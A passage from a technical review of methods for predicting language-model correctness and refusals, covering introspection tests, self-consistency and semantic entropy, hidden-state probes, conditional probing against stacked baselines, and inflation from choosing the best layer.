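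In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether a self-report needs internal access. They re-examined an experiment in which Ji-An and colleagues sorted short descriptions of people's actions into two groups according to Llama 3.1 8B's hidden state as it read them. Ji-An and colleagues then showed the model some descriptions with their groups and asked it to assign new ones. They took success as evidence that the model can monitor its own hidden states.

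Singh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the same number of examples, using only layer-0 inputs. These are the fixed vectors of the description's tokens, averaged over the text before the model does any processing. The classifier matched or outperformed the model's self-reports. When they instead defined the groups by an arbitrary direction in the hidden state, unrelated to the text's meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the larger group.

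The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, where models had to report whether a remembered fact or a conflicting statement in the prompt was dominant in their hidden states. A classifier that saw only the layer-0 vectors of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was 1 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the models. This comparison is less even, because the classifiers seem to have learned from several hundred examples and the models from 30.

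The layer-0 results show that these tasks can be solved from the input, but not that the models solved them that way. The results also don't refute Binder and colleagues, whose experiment Singh and colleagues did not repeat. Singh and colleagues accept that the experiment shows access to information that an outside model lacks, but they object that simulating an answer is ordinary processing and doesn't require a model to represent its own internal states.

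The same control would be useful in studies that predict correctness. Averaging the layer-0 vectors over the whole question gives a text-only baseline with almost no extra computation. The vector at the last position alone would not help, because it is the same for every question. The average still contains some information from the model, since these vectors were learned in training and may reflect how often a name appeared in the training data. Training a classifier on another model's token vectors, with the same labels, would show how much that matters.

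## Agreement among repeated samples

A model's stated confidence depends on how someone asks for it. Another way to measure uncertainty is to give the model the same prompt several times and see how often its answers match. Repeated samples are close to the best possible predictor of what a model will do. They predict correctness less reliably, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

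### Scoring ten answers

Answers to the same prompt differ because the software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The temperature, T, controls this randomness by dividing all the logits before the softmax. At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged, and lower values make the most probable tokens more likely. T = 0 stands for greedy decoding.

Suppose a model answers the question about the 1968 Best Actor award ten times, with these invented results:

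| Meaning | Answers | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rod Steiger | "Rod Steiger" (three times), "It was Rod Steiger", "Steiger won it", "The award went to Rod Steiger" | 6 | 0.6 |
| Sidney Poitier | "Sidney Poitier" (twice), "The winner was Sidney Poitier" | 3 | 0.3 |
| Paul Newman | "Paul Newman" | 1 | 0.1 |

Self-consistency takes the most common answer among the samples, and the agreement score is that answer's share. If 6 of 10 samples give the same answer, for example, the score is 0.6. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* to make answers more accurate. A majority vote over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also found that accuracy was higher on questions where more samples agreed, and suggested using agreement to estimate the model's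 uncertainty.

Semantic entropy uses the shares of all the groups:

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and ln 10 = 2.30 if no two did. Without the grouping, "Rod Steiger" and "It was Rod Steiger" would count as different answers, and the entropy would be 1.83. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the grouping so that such differences in wording would not affect the entropy. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A small language model checks this, and its results matched human labels about 93% of the time on TriviaQA. The original method weights each answer by its probability, but later studies often use plain counts, which don't require token probabilities. For code, *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026)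 groups programs by what they do, using symbolic execution, which traces a program with symbols in place of specific inputs.

Agreement and entropy can rank questions differently. If six of ten answers match, the agreement score is 0.6 whether the other four match each other or all differ, but the entropy is 0.67 in the first case and 1.23 in the second.

### Predicting what the model will do

When the target is a behavior such as refusal, each sample is a direct observation of that behavior, so the share of refusals among the samples estimates the probability that the next reply will be a refusal.

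Suppose a model refuses each prompt in one half of a set with probability 0.9 and each prompt in the other half with probability 0.1. Each prompt is labeled by whether one randomly sampled reply refuses. The best possible predictor scores each prompt by its exact refusal probability, but it can't predict the outcome of the random draw. Of the prompts labeled "refused", 90% come from the first half, and of those labeled "not refused", 90% come from the second. In a random pair with one prompt of each label, the predictor ranks the refused prompt higher with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With probability 0.18, both prompts come from the same half and have the same score. AUROC counts ties as half, so the best possible value is 0.81 + 0.18 / 2 = 0.90.

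A predictor that uses one earlier reply matches the label with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Its AUROC is also 0.82 because the two labels are equally common. The majority of three earlier replies shows the prompt's usual behavior with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972, so a predictor that uses the majority has an AUROC of 0.972 × 0.9 + 0.028 × 0.1, or about 0.88.

| Predictor | AUROC |
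|---|---|
| One earlier reply | 0.82 |
| Majority of three earlier replies | 0.88 |
| Number of refusals among three earlier replies | 0.89 |
| Majority of nine earlier replies | 0.90 |
| Exact probability of refusal | 0.90 |

The limit of 0.90 also applies to probes and text classifiers. The prompt and the hidden state at its last token both exist before the model draws its first token, so neither contains information about the draw. A probe with an AUROC of 0.86 would have 90% of the highest possible above-chance score. If the two probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, the limit would be only 0.60, and a probe scoring 0.58 would be close to it. A low probe score can therefore mean that the labels are random, and probe scores from studies with different temperatures are hard to compare.

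Researchers can raise the limit by sampling many replies to each prompt and labeling the prompt with the most common outcome. In the example, nearly all the prompts in the first half would count as refused and nearly all in the second as not refused, so the limit would approach 1. These labels describe what the model usually does, which may matter less to someone about to receive a single reply.

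Refusals by real models seem to be more stable than in this example. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, at four temperatures. A judge labeled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the label derived from many samples 92.5% of the time, and 90.3% of the time at T = 1. Using three replies at T = 1 raised this to about 95%. But 83% of this model's replies were refusals, so always guessing "refuse" would also match most of the time.

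Even with greedy decoding (T = 0), between 5% and 12% of the requests got different labels across five runs. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences on the GPU and to inconsistent judging. Noise in labels from greedy answers can therefore also limit a probe's score, though usually by much less than noise in labels from random samples.

Sampling is most useful here for finding out how high a probe could score. Its drawback as a forecasting method is that the model has to reply before a system can predict whether it will refuse.

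### Predicting whether the answer is right

In the worked example, the majority answer is correct. If six answers had named Poitier and three had named Steiger, the agreement score would still be 0.6 and the entropy 0.90. Both scores depend only on group sizes, so they can predict correctness only to the extent that models tend to be right when they are consistent.

Counting how many of the ten answers are correct would avoid this problem, but it requires the answer key. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) calls this count "self-consistency". For Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, the count predicted whether the model's greedy answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.999. On the 2,000 questions used for training, all ten samples were right for 48% and all ten were wrong for 36%, so the count is almost the same as the label. It can't serve as a baseline for a probe, because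 the answer key needed to compute it could be used to grade the greedy answer directly.

The count also shows that randomness in the label barely limits predictors for this model and question set. It can supply training labels too, as it did for P(IK). When Cacioli fine-tuned the model to state a confidence based on the count, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.554 to 0.774, but the model's accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points. This was an exploratory run, done after the planned version of the experiment failed.

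Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that a model repeats. They call an error self-consistent if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same as the wrong greedy answer. For each of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they built two test sets from each of two question sets, one in which all the wrong answers were self-consistent and one in which none were. The table gives the range of AUROCs across models and question sets.

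| Detector | Wrong answers vary between samples | Wrong answers are always the same |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the finished answer | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost entirely because of how the researchers selected those errors. If every wrong answer has zero entropy, no right answer can have less, so entropy can at best score right and wrong answers equally. The probe's result is more informative, because hidden states still separated many of these errors from correct answers. But the probe used the hidden state at the last token of the answer, so the result doesn't show that the state at the end of the prompt contains the same signal.

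Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors in nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Agreement may therefore miss a growing share of errors as models get larger. Different models seldom repeat the same mistake. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This may explain why using a second model's states helped detect these errors. On Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, a probe on the model's own states scored 0.825, and a probe on the states of Llama 3.1 70B reading the same answers scored 0.874.

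### An audit of high agreement

The audit *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, July 2026) tested agreement as a confidence score on a much larger scale. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants drew 50 samples per question from GPT-4.1 family models, for a total of 265,000 samples. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which offers four options per question, and AIME, where each answer is an integer from 0 to 999.

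The rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. To compare this with the scores of probes, one can convert a correlation ρ into an approximate AUROC. If q is the share of questions with a correct majority answer and there are no ties,

AUROC ≈ 0.5 + ρ / √(12 q (1 − q))

The lowest correlation, for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, corresponds to about 0.62, and the highest, for GPT-4.1 mini on AIME, to about 0.87. Agreement was more informative on AIME for every model. A model guessing among GPQA's four options will often repeat an answer by chance, which is much less likely with AIME's thousand possible answers.

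The next table gives the GPQA results. The last column follows from the other figures.

| Model | Average agreement | Majority answer correct | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among these | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% | about 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 36% | about 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 28% | about 62% |
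| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% | about 65% |

GPT-4.1 was wrong on 52% of all the questions. When at least 80% of its sampled answers to a question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, so accepting only those answers would hardly have reduced the error rate. For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, the same rule would have reduced the error rate from 42% to 28%.

Ding concludes that agreement is least reliable for the most consistent model. The evidence for this is weaker than for GPT-4.1's overconfidence. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. In a 48-question rerun with recorded versions, GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than the mini model did, with the same accuracy, but the difference in correlation was too small to distinguish from chance. Most leading models are now trained to reason at length before answering,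 but none of these models was. A smaller test of three Claude models showed a similar pattern. Opus 4.7 had at least 80% agreement on 88% of the GPQA questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

Some of the agreement reflects the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. Changing the order between samples would reveal such a bias, but drawing more samples from one fixed prompt can't, because they all share it.

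Different models can also agree on a wrong answer. On 15 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option ten times, about twice as often as their general preferences among the options would predict. This seems to conflict with the low overlap that Tan and colleagues found, possibly because two models can easily make the same mistake when there are only four options. Ding also notes that a few of the questions may have wrong answer keys.

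For GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions, the audit found a correlation with correctness of 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the intervals were too wide to rank these three output-based scores. Stopping as soon as a consensus emerged reduced the average number of samples from 50 to 20 without raising the error rate. The audit did not include a probe, so it can't show whether hidden states would have done better.

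### Predicting the spread from a hidden state

A probe trained on the results of repeated sampling can make extra samples unnecessary for new questions. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each training question at T = 1, computed their semantic entropy, and labeled the question "high" or "low". They then trained a logistic regression to predict this label from a single hidden state. Because the labels come from the model's own answers, training requires no answer key.

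Kossen and colleagues tested the probe on now-obsolete models such as Llama 2, at the end of the prompt and at the end of the answer. It predicted whether entropy was high with AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.95 at the end of the answer, and did slightly worse at the end of the prompt. Some of this performance came from a shortcut on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Many of these are yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers and so tend to have low entropy. For Llama 2 7B, even very early layers gave high scores on BioASQ, and Kossen and colleagues think the probe was mostly recognizing the yes-or-no format.

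Kossen et al. also tested how well semantic entropy probes predict whether an answer is correct, comparing them with probes trained directly on right and wrong answers. Both used hidden states from the end of the answer. They did about equally well on familiar question sets. On new ones, the entropy probes had an AUROC 2 to 11 points higher, depending on the model, but still lower than sampling itself. One explanation the paper gives is that correctness probes use a question's domain as a shortcut.

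Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) made the comparison at the end of the prompt in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of three question sets, holding out 150 per set for testing. The table gives AUROCs for predicting correctness, averaged over the models.

| Question set | Sampled semantic entropy | Semantic entropy probe | Correctness probe | Answer-token probabilities |
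|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| BioASQ | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| MedicalQA | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Sampling has the highest average on all three sets. It beat the correctness probe in eight of the 12 combinations of model and question set, tied in one and lost in three. Its average lead is only 0.03 to 0.04, and sampling requires ten extra answers per question.

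In one of the three exceptions, Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, the correctness probe scored 0.888 and sampling scored 0.844. All ten samples agreed on many of these questions, including a substantial number that the model got wrong. Entropy gave all of those questions the same score, but the probe still separated many of the right answers from the wrong ones. Phillips and colleagues report no text-only baseline, so some of the probe's advantage may come from information in the question itself.

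The semantic entropy probe did worse than the correctness probe in nine of the 12 combinations, and the three exceptions were all on BioASQ. Kossen and colleagues found an advantage for the semantic entropy probe only on new question sets, which Phillips and colleagues did not test, so the two results don't conflict.

A better probe might perform as well as sampling. Mrykhin and Malykh insert a few learned vectors among the prompt's input vectors and train them together with the probe. Their probe reads the hidden states at the end of the prompt, yet in eight of nine combinations of model and question set it beat an ordinary linear probe that reads them after the answer. It needs its own pass over the prompt because the inserted vectors change the hidden states. The researchers did not compare it with sampling.

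### Three signals on the same questions

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, October 2026) compared sampling, a prompt-final probe and stated confidence. The study tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on six question sets, three of factual recall and three of math. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set, or cells, had 500 questions, and the model answered each question ten times at T = 0.8. As in semantic entropy probing, the probe's label for each question was whether the entropy of these answers was above or below the cell's median.

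All three signals were available for 842 test questions from ten of the cells, and the models answered 28% of these correctly. The researchers used resolution to measure how well each signal separated right from wrong answers. They sorted the questions into bins by predicted probability, squared the difference between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, and averaged the squares over all questions. If half the questions were in a bin with 48% accuracy and half in a bin with 8%, the resolution would be 0.2² = 0.04. A perfect predictor would reach 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.20.

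| Signal | Resolution | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.032 | 0.171 | 0.037 |
| Probe | 0.052 | 0.152 | 0.050 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.064 | 0.147 | 0.070 |

Sampling had twice the resolution of stated confidence but used about ten times as much inference compute. It had the largest calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed success rates, but the lowest Brier score. After the researchers adjusted stated confidence to match observed accuracy, it rarely moved far from the average success rate. This kept its calibration error small, but forecasts that stay near the average do little to distinguish successes from failures.

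The twofold ratio may understate sampling's advantage within a single question set. The researchers calibrated the signals separately in each cell and then pooled the cells, so even a signal that predicted its cell's average success rate for every question would have some resolution.

The probe reached about 80% of sampling's resolution from a single pass over the prompt, although its training labels recorded only the spread of the answers. Ghosh and colleagues trained a TF-IDF classifier on the same labels to see how much of the probe's signal was available from the words alone. They then looked for the first layer at which the probe's AUROC reached 0.65 and stayed there at the next depth tested. In nine of the 11 recall cells, the probe met this criterion after one or two layers. At the layer where it first did so, it failed to beat TF-IDF in nine of the 11 cells. The averages below come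 from their results for the individual cells.

| Predictor of high entropy | Recall, 11 cells | Math, 13 cells |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Probe, first layer above 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Probe, best depth | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The tie in early layers is unsurprising because the first layer's attention gives the last position a weighted mixture of the prompt's words, which resembles a word count. Ghosh and colleagues rightly conclude that a high score at this depth doesn't show that the model has begun to recall anything.

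At its best depth, however, the probe leads TF-IDF on recall by about 0.07 on average. This lead is inflated because the researchers kept only cells in which the probe beat TF-IDF at some depth, and took the probe's score from the best of 21 depths. Keeping only those cells probably matters little, because only four of the 28 cells with a trained probe failed any of the tests. Word counts therefore account for most of the probe's above-chance score on recall, but probably not all of it. On math they account for about half. On GSM8K, where the problems are all worded similarly, TF-IDF scored only 0.50 to 0.63.

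## Measuring what hidden states add to a combined baseline

Most of the comparisons so far test a probe against one baseline at a time. In practice, a system that has the prompt also has its length, its words and the model's first-token probabilities, and one classifier can use them all. The hidden state's added value is how much better that classifier predicts when it also gets the hidden state.

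### Winning, tying and adding

A probe can outperform each baseline individually and still add nothing to their combination. Suppose a text classifier and first-token entropy each have an AUROC of 0.70, and a probe has 0.75. If the two baselines carry independent information, their combination has an AUROC of 0.77 under the normal-curve model used earlier for ParaRel, in which the squares of z add up, and the probe may contain no information that the combination lacks.

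A tie between a probe and a baseline is just as ambiguous, because the probe may or may not add information. If both have an AUROC of 0.75, combining them gives 0.83 when their information is independent and 0.75 when it is the same.

Even a probe that predicts much worse than the baseline can greatly improve predictions when combined with it. In the invented example below, a model is good at science and bad at history. The baseline predicts from the topic alone. The hidden state marks only the exceptions, with −1 for a science question the model will get wrong and +1 for a history question it will get right.

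| Questions | Number | Topic | Hidden state | Topic + 2 × hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, answered correctly | 45 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Science, answered wrongly | 5 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| History, answered correctly | 5 | 0 | +1 | 2 |
| History, answered wrongly | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The topic alone has an AUROC of 0.90 and the hidden state alone about 0.60, so subtracting one from the other suggests that the hidden state is worthless. But the sum in the last column is above 0 for every correct answer and at most 0 for every wrong one, which gives an AUROC of 1. The hidden state has raised the baseline's AUROC by 0.10, and this is its added value:

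added value = AUROC(baseline + hidden state) − AUROC(baseline)

### Conditional probing

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed this comparison for studies of grammar. They train one probe on the baseline's vector followed by zeros, and a second on the baseline's vector followed by the hidden state, and subtract the first score from the second. When the score is prediction loss, the result estimates a conditional form of the usable information that Xu and colleagues defined:

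I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

The first term is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family V can reach using the baseline signals B. The second is the lowest average loss when the predictors can also use the hidden state h. The difference is how much adding h to B lowers the loss.

How a study accounts for the baseline can change its conclusion. When Hewitt and colleagues subtracted the baseline's score, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers of RoBERTa, an earlier language model. With conditional probing, they found that only the information already in the input vectors faded, while the rest persisted into deeper layers.

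If V contained every possible function and B contained the whole prompt, the difference would always be zero, because the hidden state is computed from the prompt. A positive added value means that the classifiers in V could not extract the information from the baseline in the form they received it. The added value also depends on which classifiers V contains. If the hidden state in the example marked every exception with a 1, without indicating its direction, no linear combination with the topic would exceed 0.90, but a classifier that reversed the topic's prediction for marked questions would reach 1. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear form can hold a lot of information, little of it usable.

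Xu and colleagues proved that usable information is never negative, since a predictor can ignore an unhelpful input. Measured added value can still be negative, because a classifier trained on limited data gives some weight to noise. AUROC depends only on how the questions are ranked, so a hidden state that made the predicted probabilities more accurate without changing the ranking would reduce the loss but have an added value of zero.

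### Five blocks and a stacked baseline

Li and colleagues applied the idea to errors in cybersecurity answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B. In the open-ended recall task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and gives its catalog identifier. An answer counts as wrong if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist. In the multiple-choice task, the model picks one of four options.

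The baseline has five blocks of information, none of which uses hidden states. The table gives each block's AUROC for Qwen.

| Block | Open-ended recall | Multiple choice | AUROC, recall | AUROC, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer identity | The identifiers in the answer | The chosen letter | 0.983 | 0.488 |
| Surface form | Length, layout, number of identifiers | Option lengths, word overlap | 0.666 | 0.533 |
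| Text | The full answer | The chosen option | 0.929 | 0.530 |
| Generation and sampling | Token probabilities, agreement, stated confidence | Letter probabilities, agreement | 0.802 | 0.826 |
| Prompt | The prompt and the kind of task | The question and all options | 0.646 | 0.578 |
| All five | | | 0.989 | 0.820 |

The researchers combine the blocks by stacking. They hold out a fifth of the questions for testing and train one logistic regression per block on the rest. A second-level logistic regression then learns to weight the five scores. During its training, every score comes from a block classifier that was not trained on the question being scored. Otherwise, a text classifier with tens of thousands of word features could fit its training labels almost perfectly, and the second level would give it far too much weight. To measure what the hidden state adds, they retrain the second level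 with a sixth score, from a classifier on the hidden state, and leave the other five unchanged.

Combining blocks can also make a baseline worse. On multiple choice, all five blocks together score 0.820, slightly below the 0.826 of the generation and sampling block alone, because the second level has to estimate weights for four nearly useless scores. When a baseline scores below one of its blocks, the measured gain from adding hidden states includes recovering that loss. Li and colleagues therefore compare the baseline with each block and require 95% confidence that it is no more than 0.02 worse. The baseline passed for both models on both tasks, although about 0.006 of Qwen's multiple-choice gain only makes up for this loss. The combined baseline in the physics study by Mishra and colleagues would have failed, since it scored 0.022 below entropy alone, so part of the 0.067 gain from adding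 hidden states (95% interval −0.001 to 0.137) only makes up for that loss.

| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden state alone | Both | Added value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 0.0006 to 0.0028 |
| Recall, Llama | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 0.0014 to 0.0075 |
| Choice, Qwen | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 0.0189 to 0.0389 |
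| Choice, Llama | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 0.0447 to 0.0751 |
| Choice, Llama, full response in baseline | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 | 0.0264 to 0.0515 |

The paper's main figures are gains of about 0.004 on recall and 0.039 on multiple choice. The multiple-choice figure is Llama's gain in the last row. In the row above, the baseline contains the text of the chosen option but not the explanation Llama usually writes, which has a median length of 886 characters. Adding the full response raised the baseline by 0.022 and the combined predictor by only 0.001, so about a third of the original gain came from information available in the response text. Qwen usually replies with a single letter, and its gain hardly changed, at 0.028.

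A much weaker baseline produces a much larger gain from adding the hidden state. When the researchers removed the generation and sampling block, Qwen's multiple-choice baseline fell to 0.568 and the gain rose from 0.029 to 0.257, although the combined predictor got worse. Judged by the gain alone, the hidden state would seem to have become about nine times as useful.

The gain on recall is small for a similar reason. Qwen's baseline is already at 0.989, so no signal could add more than 0.011. In the normal-curve model, the new information in the hidden state would have an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.70 by itself for both models on both tasks, if the full-response baseline is used for Llama's multiple choice. The normal-curve model is only a rough guide this close to the maximum, but it suggests that the tenfold difference between gains of 0.004 and 0.039 is mostly due to how much room the baselines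 leave for improvement.

Qwen's recall baseline gets most of its strength from the identifiers, which alone give an AUROC of 0.983. The same identifiers can occur in training and test answers, so a classifier may be memorizing which ones don't exist. To check this, Li and colleagues planned to test on identifiers absent from training, but they could not split the data that way because shared prompts and identifiers linked nearly all the answers. In a separate prediction task, they divided the identifiers into five groups and redefined both the labels and the hidden states to cover one group at a time. The baseline there had an AUROC of 0.809, the hidden state alone had 0.832, and the added value was 0.029 (0.014 to 0.043). This baseline narrowly failed the check against its parts, but it passed after the researchers repaired a numerical fault in some of the token probabilities, and the gain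 was then 0.027. Because the task is different, this larger gain doesn't show how much hidden states would add on unfamiliar identifiers in the original task.

All these hidden states come from the answer. On recall they are averages over the identifier tokens, and on multiple choice they are the states at the chosen letter, so the sizes of the gains don't apply to the state at the end of the prompt. That state doesn't include the answer, which should reduce how much it adds. But a forecast made at that point also can't use the answer's text or agreement among samples, so the baseline is weaker too. Qwen's multiple-choice result is the closest match because its state is usually only one token past the end of the prompt.

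The procedure carries over to prompt-final states. A study could combine the question's text, an embedding, first-token probabilities and confidence stated in advance, compare this baseline with each of its parts, and then add the probe's score. It could also fix the layer beforehand, as Li and colleagues did by always reading the state at 70% of the model's depth.

### Surface features, hidden states and both

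Kirin measured how much hidden states add to the baseline at an earlier stage, using states from the first tokens of the model's reasoning. The model, Ouro-RLTT, is a looped model that applies the same 48 layers four times to every token. Kirin averaged the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 generated tokens (96 for GSM8K), using answers that had not yet stated a conclusion.

| Questions | Baseline | Baseline alone | Hidden alone | Both | Increase (95% interval) |
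|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, first set | Token probabilities | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Logic, second set | Token probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Logic, second set | The same and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
| Logic, second set | The same and the prompt-final state | 0.709 | 0.683 | 0.758 | 0.049 (0.008 to 0.089) |
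| GSM8K | Token probabilities and problem features | 0.620 | 0.632 | 0.678 | 0.059 (−0.039 to 0.156) |

In the first two rows, "both" equals "hidden alone" because of a flaw in the combined probe. Kirin compressed 24,576 hidden coordinates together with a handful of surface features. In an earlier set of 170 questions, the surface features kept 0.011% of the weight after compression, so the combined probe was in effect a probe on the hidden states. The increases in those two rows therefore measure the difference between two separate predictors, not the gain from combining them. In the later rows, only the hidden states are compressed, and the surface features are added afterwards at full weight.

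In the third row, a real example of a tie, the baseline scores 0.681, the hidden states score 0.683, and the two combined score 0.734. The normal-curve model would give 0.75 if their information were fully independent, so they seem to overlap only partly. But the test answers include only 59 errors, and how the software assigns questions to training folds affects whether the increase is distinguishable from zero. Over 31 random assignments, the increase ranged from 0.052 to 0.064, and the interval excluded zero in 16.

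One of the question features is which option is correct. Kirin included it because the hidden states contain that information, which makes it a fair control. But this feature wouldn't be available for a new question, so the baseline in the third row is stronger than any a system could use in practice.

In the same study, adding the prompt-final state to a baseline of question features raised AUROC by 0.026 (−0.010 to 0.058) on the second logic set and by 0.012 (−0.093 to 0.122) on 2,000 GSM8K problems. The gain was 0.167 (0.042 to 0.285) on a separate set of 600 GSM8K problems, but the baseline there had an AUROC of 0.445, worse than chance. For this model, the prompt-final state seems to contain little information about success beyond the question's difficulty, although the intervals are compatible with a moderate gain.

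Hidden states also add less as more signals become available. Kirin built a baseline from the question features and the lengths, probabilities and agreement of the four finished answers sampled for each question. Adding the early probe to this baseline no longer measurably improved decisions about which answers to reject.

### Two answers to one question

A combined baseline can control only for the measures of difficulty it includes. Kirin removed difficulty as a factor by comparing a correct and a wrong answer to the same question. Because the prompt is identical, nothing about the question can help tell the correct answer from the wrong one.

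On the second logic set, the probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline of token probabilities and question features. So the hidden states contain information besides difficulty, but the text may contain it too. A TF-IDF classifier that used the prompt and the same 48 tokens was right on 75% of the pairs. The probe and the classifier both seem to detect how soon an answer will commit to a conclusion. Over all 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong answer stated its conclusion first, and 52% of the time otherwise. On GSM8K, it was right on only 53% of 253 pairs, which is consistent with guessing.

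A prompt-final probe can't pass this test, whatever its state contains. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the probe gets the same vector for each and scores every pair as a tie. The equivalent test for a prompt-final state keeps the question fixed and changes the model, as in the comparisons between self-probes and external probes.

### The best of 29 layers

Choosing the best layer on the test data inflates a probe's score, as Kazei notes, and a simple calculation shows by how much.

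Suppose every layer of a 28-layer model is equally informative, and the 29 measured scores differ only through independent, normally distributed errors. The highest score is then expected to be about 2.0 standard errors above the true value. Under the same assumptions, the highest of four baseline scores is expected to be 1.0 standard errors above it. A probe no better than the baselines would therefore appear to lead by one standard error, or 0.03 AUROC if the standard error is 0.03.

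Real layers make similar mistakes on the same questions, and this correlation reduces the expected excess. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

| Correlation between scores | Best of 29 | Best of 4 | Advantage to the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With a correlation of 0.9 on both sides and a standard error of 0.03, the advantage is about 0.01. The advantage is also smaller if one layer is much better than the others, because chance then rarely affects which layer scores highest. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured it directly for 12 layers per model and found that the best layer's accuracy was 0.001 to 0.019 higher than that of a layer chosen on separate data. An advantage of this size can't explain a lead of 0.10, but it is as large as many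 leads in this field, including the margins of a few points that Kazei found for Qwen3-1.7B.

Choosing the layer without the test answers avoids this problem. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses it by cross-validation on the training data. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) also repeats its whole analysis, including the search over layers, on 200 sets of randomly swapped labels. If none of these runs matches the real score, chance and selection together probably don't explain it. That result shows some signal, but it doesn't correct any inflation in the score or show that the probe beats a baseline.

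### Weak baselines, related prompts and missing intervals

Researchers often put more effort into the probe than into the baselines it is compared with, and this can change the outcome. On the first logic set, the probe's AUROC of 0.758 beat a TF-IDF classifier on the same text by 0.118 (0.032 to 0.206), but when Kirin fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model often used for classification, on that text, it scored 0.770. A single fine-tuned text model isn't a safe standard either. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B reached only 0.552, and DeBERTa fell to 0.523 when the labels came from the first conclusion in each answer instead of the last. A simple baseline can also match a probe. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* reports that when models write their own answers, ten features of the visible text predict correctness at least as well as hidden states do.

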